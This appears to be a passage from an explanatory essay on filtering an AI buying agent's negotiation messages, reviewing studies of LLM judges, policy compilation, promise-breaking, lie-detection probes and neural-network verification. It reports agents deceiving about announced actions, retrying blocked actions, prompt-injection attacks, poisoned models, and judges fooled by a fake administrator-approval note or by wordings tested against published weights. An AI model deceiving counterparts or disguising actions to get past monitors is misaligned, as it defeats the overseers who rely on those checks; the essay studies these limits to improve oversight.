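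Ray then repeatedly calibrated each judge on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. At a risk target of 5%, all 23 filters blocked everything. Even a perfect judge would have led to this result, because each calibration half had only 17 or 18 of the 35 violations and the method needs 19. At a target of 10%, a filter using Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, missed 1% of violations and wrongly blocked 78% of permitted instructions.

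Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are violations. At these rates, the filter would typically let through at most one violation, but it would also block about 741 of the 950 permitted proposals, so a buyer's agent using it could hardly negotiate. Only about 1 in 16 of the blocked proposals would be a violation.

The result was much better when three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 judged a separate set of 60 tool calls that Ray put together. The table applies the error rates at the 10% target to the same 1,000 proposals.

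| Judge and test set | Violations missed, of 50 | Permitted proposals blocked, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AgentDojo instructions | Under 1 | 741 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 60 tool calls | 3 | 551 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 60 tool calls | 3 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, 60 tool calls | 2 | 38 |

These last three rows are rough because the set is so small, but a difference between 741 and 29 is hard to attribute to chance. A likely reason is that the judges saw the AgentDojo instructions without the surrounding conversation, so they lacked some of the information they needed to tell which instructions came from an attacker. Ray notes that nothing in the text of several attackers' goals shows that they came from an attacker.

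Classifiers built for safety can also miss many violations. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to detect harmful content, caught 85% of the violations among the 60 tool calls and 54% on AgentDojo, with false-block rates of about 10% on both. A firm that used a general safety classifier to enforce clause C might find a similar drop, since such classifiers aren't built to detect a threat to tell a supplier's customers about late deliveries.

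Most of the 23 judges were small or are now old, although Claude Opus 4.5 was among them. They scored isolated instructions, none of which was a move in a negotiation. The 78% is therefore evidence of how badly the trade-off can turn out, not an estimate of how a current model would perform when enforcing clause C.

### Newer models

More recent tests show that judges do much better on narrow questions than on broad ones. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three language models with human annotators on 200 samples of coding agents' work. The models agreed strongly with people on specific checks, such as those on file reading and using up resources. They struggled to tell whether an agent had followed its instructions overall, because that required tracking every action through a long log.

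Giving a judge more information about the task does not always make it reliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could detect agents that wrongly reported success on τ²-Bench. No combination of five models and various prompts reached an AUC above 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. On a second benchmark, judges tended to treat a long series of tool calls as evidence that the work was done, whether or not any call had changed anything. The strongest judge in these tests was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025.

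Models from 2026 can still miss most violations. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) used a committee of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 to look for policy violations. In 30 runs from a benchmark called ClawsBench, people found five violations, and the committee found one of them. The committee agreed with the human verdict on 24 runs, one fewer than a judge that always answered "no violation" would have. Five violations are too few to estimate a miss rate reliably, and the two human annotators had disagreed on three runs.

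Language-model judges can also flag acceptable behaviour as a violation. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, built a simulated flight-booking assistant with 20 policies. Code could check 16 of them, and a language model helped to judge the other four, which included whether the assistant had obtained explicit confirmation and whether it had revealed internal pricing. On 207 cases that people also labelled, the judge reported a violation in 77% and people in 20%. The judge missed only 4 violations but wrongly flagged 121 acceptable cases, or about 73% of all acceptable cases. Mishra and colleagues then rescored all their results with fixed code.

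Checking clause C one message at a time may miss a threat, because pressure can build up over many messages. A buyer that mentions a supplier's debts in one message and its bank in another may never send a message that is a threat by itself. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines what judges miss in commercial transaction agents, separates defects that appear within one turn from those that depend on several turns.

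### What the agent does after a block

All the error rates above come from recorded examples, where a block has no consequences. In a live negotiation, the agent learns that the filter blocked its message and does something else. In Ray's example, two agents behave identically until they are blocked, when one gives up and the other may propose a new violation. Records of unfiltered negotiations look the same for both agents, so no analysis of those records and the judge's scores can show how often the filter will have to intervene.

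Ray therefore ran an agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with attacks, first without a filter and then with each of two judges checking its tool calls:

| Filter | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, high threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

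The smaller judge stopped nearly all the attacks, but mostly because it blocked nearly every call. In the office-work episodes, where no attack ever succeeded, it blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The reduction with the larger judge was not statistically significant.

In a second run, Ray compared the same 389 episodes with and without a filter. The smaller judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only when it was running. For the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking one action sometimes led the agent into a different attack. Some of these cases may be noise, because the number of successful attacks without a filter also changed, from 45 to 38, when Ray repeated those episodes.

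Other evidence confirms that agents try again. On the 108 long tasks in the Toolathlon benchmark, the policy engine built by Tiffany and colleagues blocked 233 actions, and the agent got past 84% of the blocks within one retry. With clause C, as with the list of banned phrases, the retry could be the same threat in other words. To state a miss rate, a firm would need to run its filter in realistic negotiations and have people read what the agent sends after each block.

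### One narrow question inside a fixed rule

If judges are best at narrow questions, ordinary code can do as much of the checking as possible and leave the rest to a language model. Tiffany and colleagues designed their engine, Sapien, this way. In the earlier example, the language model judges whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. The fixed part of the policy allows the agent to read that document and then send one email to one fixed address. The model receives the document and the email but not the rest of the agent's history, so misleading text has fewer ways to reach it.

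The action goes ahead only if the fixed conditions hold and the model answers yes. A wrong "yes" therefore can't allow anything that the fixed conditions forbid. At worst, the model's check adds no further restriction, and the recipient gets a bad summary. A wrong "no" still blocks an action that should be allowed. In one test, a model refused an update to a rent "standing order" because the banking system had stored it as a one-time payment.

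Tiffany and colleagues measured the protection from the fixed part alone by assuming that the attacker controls the agent completely and that every question to a language model gets the answer "yes". Under these assumptions, the policies still ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, depending on the model that wrote them, and 65% of 212 attacks on Toolathlon. With the policies in place, agents completed 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks.

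This protects the buyer's money well but does little to enforce clause C. The fixed part can limit the agent to one supplier, ten messages and a price of 100, but a threat sent to that supplier through the permitted channel complies with all of these limits. Similarly, on each of the two benchmarks, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien's fixed rules failed to stop depended on the meaning of some text, such as an attack that changes a rejection into a "strong hire" in a summary of job interviews. Only the judge checks for threats under clause C, so in the worst case every threat gets through. The fixed part still helps a little, because the ten-message limit also limits the number of threats.

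### Compiling a policy into small questions

A policy can also be broken into several narrow questions. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) turn a written policy into a program with three kinds of components. *Predicates* are classification questions that a small language model answers with only a label. *Extractors* are ordinary code that picks out a passage or counts something. The remaining code selects which question to ask about which passage and combines the answers into a verdict.

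A program for clause C might use these questions:

- Does the message say or imply that the buyer will do something?
- Would that action harm the supplier?
- Would the buyer gain from the action even if the supplier never heard of it?

The code would report a threat if the answers were yes, yes and no. It would pass the message about the closing port because of the first answer, and the message about another supplier because of the third. If the verdict is wrong, the firm can find out which answer caused it.

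SCOPE builds such programs automatically. It starts with a program that poses the whole policy as one question, and runs it on a small set of examples labelled by people. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, traces each error to a badly worded question or to the code, and rewrites the program. It also writes new examples that the program is likely to get wrong. Another run of the model labels each new example from the full policy without seeing the intended answer, and SCOPE keeps the example only if the label matches that answer. The cycle stops after eight rounds, or sooner if the program gets 98% of the examples right. The finished program needs only the small model.

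Mazza and Levi tested this on four tasks. The table shows accuracy, except in the last row, which shows the overlap between the chosen and correct items.

| Task | GPT-5.4 nano, whole policy | GPT-5.4 nano, compiled program | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check an automated critic's verdicts on coaching messages | 60% | 85% | 94% |
| Check that a support agent hands over a customer exactly when it should | 56% | 82% | 89% |
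| Check that a research plan follows the rules | 59% | 87% | 89% |
| Identify which items on a screen a user means | 38% | 78% | 82% |

Compiling the policy brought a very small model's performance close to that of a large one that reasons at length, but the remaining errors still matter for a filter. If a program with 85% accuracy made errors equally often on violations and permitted actions, then among the 1,000 proposals it would miss 7 or 8 of the 50 violations and block about 142 of the 950 permitted actions. That is far fewer than 741, but it is still more than three false blocks for each violation caught.

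The programs were also more consistent. Mazza and Levi ran the screen task five times with each of several models. When two open models ran the compiled program, 5% to 7% of the examples got a different answer at least once. With the whole policy in one prompt, the figure was 37% for GPT-5.5 and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Inconsistency is a problem in a filter because the agent can resend a blocked message. A threat with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The filter can store its verdicts to block exact repeats, but this won't stop the agent from resending the threat with slightly different wording.

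A compiled program is not guaranteed to match the policy. Mazza and Levi state that the program's correctness depends on how the strong model interprets the policy, and that verifying such programs is an open problem. If the strong model treats every mention of another supplier as a threat, the program will learn to do the same from that model's examples. The code that combines the answers is exact, but it does not correct answers that are wrong.

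How much this matters depends on where the facts come from. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) gave three kinds of checker the same structured facts about what a tool does and what the current task permits. Formal logic rules, hand-written scoring code and a language model all classified the 20 test scenarios correctly. The test is small, but it suggests that applying a rule is easy once the checker has the facts. In the program for clause C, the difficult fact is the answer to the third question, whether the buyer would gain from carrying out the action anyway. The message may not contain this information, in which case rewording the question won't help.

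## Checking intentions and good faith

Clause D forbids the buyer's agent to make a promise it does not intend to keep. A judge can look for a threat in what a message conveys, but an insincere promise has to convey exactly what a sincere one does in order to deceive.

Suppose two buyers get a discount by promising to order again in the spring, and neither does, one because it lost its funding and the other because it never meant to. If they sent the same messages and made the same payments, their traces are identical. Any check based only on the trace, even one that uses a better judge, must give both buyers the same verdict and so be wrong about one of them.

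A trace can still change the probability that a buyer was sincere. Suppose 90% of buyers who make this promise are sincere. Sincere buyers reorder 80% of the time, and insincere buyers reorder 10% of the time because they end up needing the parts. Out of 1,000 buyers, 180 sincere and 90 insincere ones fail to reorder. A broken promise therefore raises the chance that the buyer was insincere from 10% to 33%, but two-thirds of the buyers who broke their promise were sincere when they made it. Another 10 buyers were insincere but reordered anyway, so their traces show no broken promise.

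### Three kinds of bad faith

People use "bad faith" for at least three things. A buyer may break a promise, which becomes visible when the deadline passes. A buyer may make a promise it already plans to break, which clause D forbids, but the plan is hidden at the time. Or a buyer may negotiate without promising anything or aiming to reach a deal, perhaps to learn the seller's prices.

Experiments show that language models can break a promise without having planned to break it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, assigned public promises to nine models in simple games and let each model choose its action privately. The models broke the promises in 56.6% of scenarios. Because the experimenters had written the promises, no model had made one insincerely. When they broke a promise, most of the models usually did not acknowledge it in their reasoning.

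In a second experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models made their own promises. Each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then acted. In a game where five diners split a bill equally, GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7% of the time, and its private plans had nearly always described the deception in advance. In another game, where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses, only 4.5% of the same model's breaches appeared in its plans. In most of its breaches there, it announced the action it had planned and then took a different one.

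Some agents may also plan to deceive but then keep their promises, which still breaks clause D. A broken promise can also leave everyone better off. Groups of Llama-4-Maverick agents usually announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones. They earned 2.99 each, compared with 2.00 for the GPT-5.2 agents, who all ordered expensive meals.

### Detecting lies in Diplomacy

To test a detector of insincere promises, researchers need to know what the speakers intended. A 2020 dataset of twelve Diplomacy games between people comes close to recording this, because the players marked whether each message they sent was a lie. They marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies.

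Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used this dataset to build and test a detector that works in three steps:

1. A parser converts the message into proposed moves, both those the sender asks for and those the sender promises.
2. A learned value function, a neural network that estimates each player's future reward from the position and the moves, scores the proposal. It comes from Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing program.
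3. A classifier combines the scores with a numerical encoding of the text and decides whether the message is a lie.

The value function produces three scores:

- *Bait* is what the recipient gains by following the proposal instead of its own plan, if the sender keeps the promise.
- *Switch* is what the recipient loses, after following the proposal, if the sender makes a different move from the one promised.
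- *Edge* is what a sender who breaks the promise gains from the recipient's following the proposal.

Suppose that if the sender keeps its promise, the recipient can expect a reward of 10 from its own plan or 14 from the proposal. Bait is then 14 − 10 = 4. If the recipient would get only 5 after a betrayal, switch is 14 − 5 = 9. If the betrayal would earn the sender 12 when the recipient follows the proposal and 7 when it doesn't, edge is 12 − 7 = 5. When all three scores are high, the offer may be too good to be true.

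The test used 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies. In the table, *precision* is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and *recall* is the share of lies that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Value scores and text | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| Value scores and text, with parses corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |

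The main detector caught 19 lies, missed 61 and raised one false alarm. In 41 of the missed lies, the parser had not turned any proposal into moves, so the value function had nothing to score. None of those 41 were in the category of deceptive moves; the other categories include feigned loyalty, false excuses and withheld information. A buyer could similarly mislead a seller by writing "we see this as a long partnership" without naming an order, a date or a quantity.

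The false alarm concerned a German player who promised not to interfere with a Russian move and kept the promise, even though Germany could have gained by breaking it. The three scores measure how tempting a betrayal is, which is evidence about intention but not a direct measure of it. A seller might still use such scores to decide when to ask for a guarantee.

The language model flagged 55% of the lies but also about 45% of the honest messages (412 of them), so it did little better than chance. It relied too heavily on Cicero's predictions of each player's moves and treated other reasonable moves as signs of deception. It was also a small model from 2024, so its score is poor evidence about current models.

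A later paper, *PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025), also used a small model on the same dataset and reached a macro F1 score of 0.60. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages the F1 for lies with the F1 for honest messages. Because only about 4.9% of messages are marked as lies, a detector that calls every message honest would score about 0.49.

When Wongkamjan and colleagues moved to a much larger collection of games, they no longer had the players' own labels, so human reviewers compared the promises in flagged messages with the sender's later moves. The detector's precision was 0.727 by that standard, which identifies broken promises rather than insincere ones.

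Even checking whether a player broke a promise requires first establishing that the player made one. Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, tried to detect when two Diplomacy players had agreed on a move. Their system uses GPT-4o to find the places that the players mention. A specialized model then predicts each unit's move with and without the conversation, and a classifier uses the difference between the predictions to decide whether the players reached an agreement. The system had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.48, compared with 0.26 and 0.47 for GPT-4o alone.

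Kulkarni and colleagues then ran the system on the rest of their 140 games. It detected 11,008 agreements, and the players made the agreed move in 8,344 cases, or 76%. Because the system's precision was 0.63, many of the other 24% could be conversations in which nobody had agreed to anything, rather than betrayals. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) used one language-model judge to extract promises and another to compare them with the next orders, so its betrayal rates depend on both judges being right.

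A buyer and seller can avoid this source of error by making promises in a fixed format, with separate fields for the action and the deadline.

### Good faith in labour law

American labour law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. The National Labor Relations Act, as quoted by the federal appeals judge Edwards, requires employers and unions "to meet at reasonable times and confer in good faith". CalChamber's *Duty to Bargain in Good Faith* explains that this duty does not compel either side to accept a proposal or make a concession. A party can therefore refuse every offer and still be bargaining in good faith.

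Some acts breach the duty to bargain whatever the party intended. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), an employer negotiating with a union over wages and sick leave introduced automatic wage increases, granted merit raises and changed sick leave without first consulting the union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) ordered the employer to stop, but an appeals court refused to enforce the order because the Board had not found subjective bad faith. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the changes broke the duty to bargain even without such a finding. The Board still relied on *Katz* when it again restricted employers' unilateral changes, according to the NLRB's *Board Revises Standard on Employers' Duty to Bargain Before Changing Terms* (2023).

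A filter can enforce much of this rule by blocking changes to any term under negotiation. Deciding when the talks are over is harder, because recognizing an impasse takes judgment. In *Katz*, the Court accepted the Board's finding that the employer had acted before any possible impasse. Two software agents could instead agree that talks end on a fixed date or when either side sends a particular message.

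*Surface bargaining* means going through the motions of negotiation with no intention of reaching agreement. To decide whether an employer has done this, a tribunal considers the employer's conduct "viewed in its entirety", according to CalChamber's *Violating an Employer's Duty to Bargain*. One sign is a set of proposals that would leave the union with almost no role. An appeals court opinion published by FindLaw lists single acts by an employer, such as suspending merit increases, separately from a charge of surface bargaining that covers almost 14 months.

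The NLRB's *Collective bargaining* page lists a similar mixture of rules for unions. They may not refuse to meet at reasonable times or withhold relevant information that the employer requests. They also may not engage in surface bargaining.

A tribunal can review the whole record afterwards, but a filter has to decide before each message goes out, and in surface bargaining no single message is the breach. A filter that blocked a buyer's tenth low offer because the previous nine were also low would stop an insincere buyer, but also a sincere one with a small budget. The legal practice that carries over best to a filter is prohibiting particular acts outright. This leaves some bad faith unpunished, unless the parties also appoint somebody to review the whole negotiation.

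### Replacing intention with performance

The firm could replace clause D with "if our agent promises to reorder by 30 April, we will reorder by 30 April". Anyone with the order records can check this afterwards, and a buyer with a good record may find it easier to get discounts. But compliance with the new clause depends on whether the buyer reorders, not on whether its promise was sincere. The 180 honest buyers in the earlier example who failed to reorder would be in breach, while the 10 insincere ones who reordered would comply.

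The filter also needs a rule for releasing the buyer. If the seller stops making the part and tells the buyer to forget the order, the buyer does not break its promise by failing to reorder. According to *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), smaller language models kept promises even after the recipient had released them, while larger ones accepted a release from anyone who stated it directly. A filter can do better with a simple rule that only a signed message from the seller cancels the promise.

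Performance matters more if the buyer has something to lose. As with Schelling's bet, the buyer could put a bond in escrow and lose it if it doesn't reorder. Suppose the promise earns a discount of 10 and the bond is 20. A sincere buyer who fails to reorder 20% of the time expects to lose 4, which is less than the discount. An insincere buyer who fails 90% of the time expects to lose 18, so it should decline. If it posts the bond anyway and later reorders to get the money back, the seller gets the order it wanted.

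A buyer's willingness to post the bond is thus some evidence of sincerity, and the seller receives 20 if the promised order never comes. If promises have a fixed format, the filter can enforce the bond requirement exactly, by blocking any promise of a future order unless the trace already contains the deposit. However, a sincere buyer can still lose the bond through bad luck, and a small firm may not have 20 to spare for half a year.

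### Comparing the promise with a plan

The firm could require its agent to record a plan before making a promise, and have the filter compare the two. If the plan is "take the discount, do not reorder" and the message promises an order in the spring, the filter blocks the message. The comparison is simple with structured fields. It would have caught nearly all of GPT-5.2's broken announcements in the dinner game, but almost none of that model's breaches in the game where its plans described only 4.5% of them.

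The plan is also just more text from the same agent. Shi and colleagues caution that their agents' plans may not reflect the computation that produces the agents' actions, and they describe their figures as self-reported. Those agents had no reason to hide anything in the plan, but an agent trained with the filter running could learn to write "reorder in spring" every time, because the filter allows promises accompanied by that plan.

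A stronger requirement is that the agent take a first step towards keeping the promise. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied promises that an assistant has no means of keeping, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. A language model extracts each promise from the reply, and mostly fixed rules then determine whether the assistant had a tool that could carry it out and whether it called the tool in the same turn. With no tools and no information about their own limits, four small models made empty promises or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Even when they had the right tool, all the models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes made the promise without using it.

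The same check suits the promise to reorder. The agent may not be running in the spring, and the decision may belong to a purchasing manager who has never heard of the promise. The filter could therefore allow the agent to make the promise only if it has just scheduled the order in the firm's purchasing system. The scheduled order shows that the promise can be kept and that somebody has prepared to keep it. An insincere buyer could still cancel the order in March, but a filter that also controls cancellations can block this.

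### Looking inside the agent

A firm can't directly observe a person's intentions, but it can record every number that its agent's neural network computes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains one copy of a model to describe the network's internal activity in English and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone, rewarding descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet, the description included a plan to end with "rabbit" before the model had written the line. A similar description might reveal an agent's plan not to reorder.

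Anthropic also tested the method on a model that it had trained to have a hidden motive. Auditors who used the readouts identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools, but most attempts still failed. The readouts sometimes contain invented details, and the method takes too much computation to run on every word of a long transcript.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to how the descriptions are scored during training. A description can contain enough information to pick out the right internal state and still be wrong about what that state does. Changing the state and observing the behaviour is a better test. When researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and altered the network's activity to match, the model ended its line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst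 and Geld accept that such results show a causal link between the state and the behaviour, but argue that the results don't show whether the state is a belief or something else, such as a representation of the instructions.

Other researchers train *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it is lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested two probes and a classifier based on the model's answer probabilities. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed, so guessing scores 0.5. On models prompted to lie, the median scores were 0.81 to 0.85. On models trained to conceal something, they fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A judge that could read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed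 the secret. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that many probes track features such as obedience rather than truth. In one test, a model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", obeys it. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of three such tests, but a new probe passed all three, so this weakness may be fixable. The weakness matters for bargaining because a firm may instruct its agent to promise future orders, and a probe that tracks obedience could then miss that the promise is insincere.

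Even a perfect lie detector would also miss some breaches of clause D. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. An agent trained to get good prices could promise future orders because such promises have earned discounts, without having any plan for the spring. The agent would break clause D because it does not intend to reorder, but a detector that looks for a concealed plan would find nothing.

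The seller also needs the intention to last. An inspection in November can at best show what the agent intends at that time, and the firm can replace the agent or change its instructions before spring. The 20 in escrow better protects a seller who mainly wants the second order.

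## Whether a learned check brings back the opacity

The firm wanted a filter because nobody can read a neural network's weights and tell what it will do. But a filter for clause B may depend on a learned estimate of the seller's cost, and a filter for clause C depends on a judge, which is also a neural network. Suppose the buyer conceals nothing, so the seller has the judge's code and weights and proof that this judge is the one running. How well can the seller then predict what the filter will block?

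The spending cap's verdict is predictable in every case, including for amounts nobody has tried, because it depends only on whether the sum spent so far plus the proposed amount exceeds 100.

The seller can run the judge on any message to learn the verdict, but each run covers only that message. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^150 different 50-word messages, so for nearly all of them the seller has to extrapolate from its tests, as it would have had to do with the agent itself.

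### What the weights reveal

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives two tiny networks, each with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. In one, every weight is 0, 1 or −1, and a reader can work out that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93.

The second network returns 0.07 when both inputs are −5, although it also seems from those three tests to return the larger number, with small errors. It can never return less than 0.07, because its three output weights are all positive and it adds 0.07 at the end. A patient reader can spot this in a network with nine weights, but a judge may have billions.

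Language models are starting to help with such reading. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), two models independently translated a small network that plays the game Breakout into Python. The Python chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. However, a language model had written the network's weights, which probably made the network more orderly than a trained one.

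The same work included a test closer to the seller's problem. Without running any code, GPT-6 Astra picked out a small language model that had been poisoned during training (10 of 10 runs) and a malicious add-on to a model (23 of 32 cases). It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour. A seller who feared that the buyer had built a secret password into the judge might learn that something was wrong, but not which messages to worry about.

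Some apparent readings of a network's weights may also be guesses. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a network with 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs looks like a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, even without reading its weights.

### A proof needs a definition

The seller could ask for a proof instead of reading the weights. Bollig shows that an algorithm can decide whether a network has a given property if the network uses ReLU units and the property can be stated with linear inequalities. ReLU units pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The computation may be impractical for a large network, but proofs about neural networks are possible in principle.

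*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write the weights of small networks from plain-language specifications. The researchers proved that 12 of 15 networks were exactly correct on every input in a stated domain. One of the 12 validates the check digit of a card number and is correct for all 10^16 possible strings of digits. The researchers also proved 25 of 30 networks correct for new specifications. The other five computed taxes and came within 11 cents of the right amount for every whole-dollar input.

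All these tasks had exact definitions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that an ordinary program is simpler for a stand-alone rule with an exact definition. Checking clause A only requires adding two numbers, so a certified network would be needlessly complicated.

Nobody can prove that the judge applies clause C correctly, because the clause has no exact definition. Bollig makes the same point about image classifiers. Proving that a network recognizes dogs would require a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could write one would probably not need the network. Likewise, an exact test for threats could be built into the filter, and the judge would be unnecessary.

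"Fair" is sometimes easier to verify. Clause B defines it as a share of at least 40%, and a proof could show that the filter applies this formula correctly to any estimate of the seller's cost. But the definition refers to the seller's true cost, and the estimator receives only offers and messages. Proving that the estimate is right would require a formal account of how sellers behave at each possible cost.

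Even with better tools for stating properties of networks, the buyer and seller would have to come up with a definition of "threat" themselves. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes specifications of what a network should do as often impractical, "if not impossible", in many applications. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) extends a standard language for stating such properties and gives it a precise mathematical meaning. The buyer and seller could write their definition in such a language once they had one.

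In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to define harm with examples. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through a classifier and recorded the numbers in its last layer for each text, treating them as a point. Then they drew a box around the points and asked whether the classifier would flag every point in the box.

The last step of the classifier is a weighted sum, so its worst point is easy to find. The sum is lowest where each input with a positive weight takes its lowest value in the box and each input with a negative weight takes its highest. If the weights are 2 and −1, and the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first direction and from 0 to 4 in the second, the lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2. If the classifier flags only sums above 0, it misses that point, so the box contains a hole.

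Kezins and colleagues found holes in every box for all three classifiers. One of the three, built on Llama-3.1-8B, had correctly classified 98.5% of 200 texts in an ordinary test. Running the classifier on the toxic texts used to draw the boxes would have exposed some of the holes, because several of those texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Even a box without holes would have proved little, because the method checks only the last layer and covers only the kinds of harm that appear among the examples. The single box for the Llama classifier contained just 23% of the toxic texts that Kezins and colleagues had held back. For clause C, the seller would learn from such a proof how the judge treats points near the sample threats, but the next threat might not be near them.

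### Stable answers can be wrong

Much of the research on verifying neural networks concerns *robustness*, which means that small changes to an input don't change the output. Robustness is convenient because it supplies a formal specification, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) observes, so nobody has to define the right answer.

For the same reason, proving that a judge is robust does not prove that its labels are correct. A judge that labels every message "no threat" is perfectly robust but misses every threat.

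A more useful judge has a similar problem wherever a small change in wording alters the meaning. "We will tell your customers" and "We will not tell your customers" differ by one word, so if a proof guarantees the same verdict on both, the judge must be wrong about one of them. Two threats may also have no words in common, and a proof that covers only small changes in wording doesn't show that the judge treats them alike.

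Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They took a model that was proven, for 87% of its test images, to keep its correct answer under any change within a set limit per pixel. They then altered images within that limit so that people would see a different digit. The model agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and on 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was still valid, but it guaranteed only that the model's answer would stay the same, even when a 3 had been changed into a 5.

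A better measure of "small" would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Their argument is that if a measure always placed messages with the same label closer together than messages with different labels, anyone could classify a new message perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

Text adds a complication because verifiers work on a sentence's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) discusses a chatbot that must recognize when a user asks whether it is human. A language model told to rephrase one such question produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If the embedding puts both questions in the same region, a proof that the classifier gives the whole region one label again guarantees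 an error, because one of the two questions is mislabeled.

### Keeping models out of the trusted part

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend concentrating proofs on components whose correctness can be specified and checked independently. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper by authors from Google, several universities and other companies, argues for keeping the model out of the trusted part of a system, however well the model behaves.

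That trusted part includes the monitor that enforces the policy, so using a language model as the monitor would bring an untrusted component into it. The paper calls such monitors "unpredictably probabilistic" because they come with no precise guarantee of how likely they are to fail. Cryptography also depends on chance, but under stated assumptions, the probability that an attacker guesses a secret key has a known bound.

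Conformal calibration comes closest to giving a bound, but it assumes that new violations resemble the old ones. Ray proves that if someone can disguise violations so that the miss rate rises by up to η per message, a guarantee of at most δ for a negotiation of *H* messages weakens to δ + *H*η. If δ is 10%, *H* is 20 and η is 5 percentage points, the bound is 110%, which guarantees nothing. A short note claiming that an administrator had approved the action misled 8 of Ray's 11 judges, raising their miss rates by 20 to 60 percentage points.

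Publishing the judge's weights is meant to make the commitment credible, but it also makes such disguises easier to find, which can help someone defeat the commitment. With a copy of the judge, they can test a million wordings in private and send the one that works. Publishing a spending cap of 100 doesn't create this problem, because a reader learns that 101 won't pass and has nothing further to try.

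The position paper would instead have the firm translate its policy into formal rules in advance. It treats that translation as unsolved and lists three open problems:

- fixing what words such as "sensitive" refer to in a given system,
- making the comparison between the prose and the rules reliable, and
- limiting how far the rules can depart from the prose.

All three arise for "threat". The firm can follow the advice and leave out the judge, but then it has no rule that faithfully captures clause C.

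### Containing the opacity

Still, a judge can be more predictable in practice than the agent it checks, because the parties can freeze it. If each side keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, it can later confirm that the same file is running, so earlier test results still apply even if the buyer has since retrained its agent. The parties should also fix the hardware and numerical settings, because a difference in rounding could change the verdict on a message that scores close to the threshold. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list 16-bit arithmetic among the settings that invalidate their proofs.

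The judge can also be much smaller than the agent, which makes it practical to run many tests, but a smaller judge can perform worse. Kezins and colleagues' GPT-2 classifier had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.99 for the one built on Llama.

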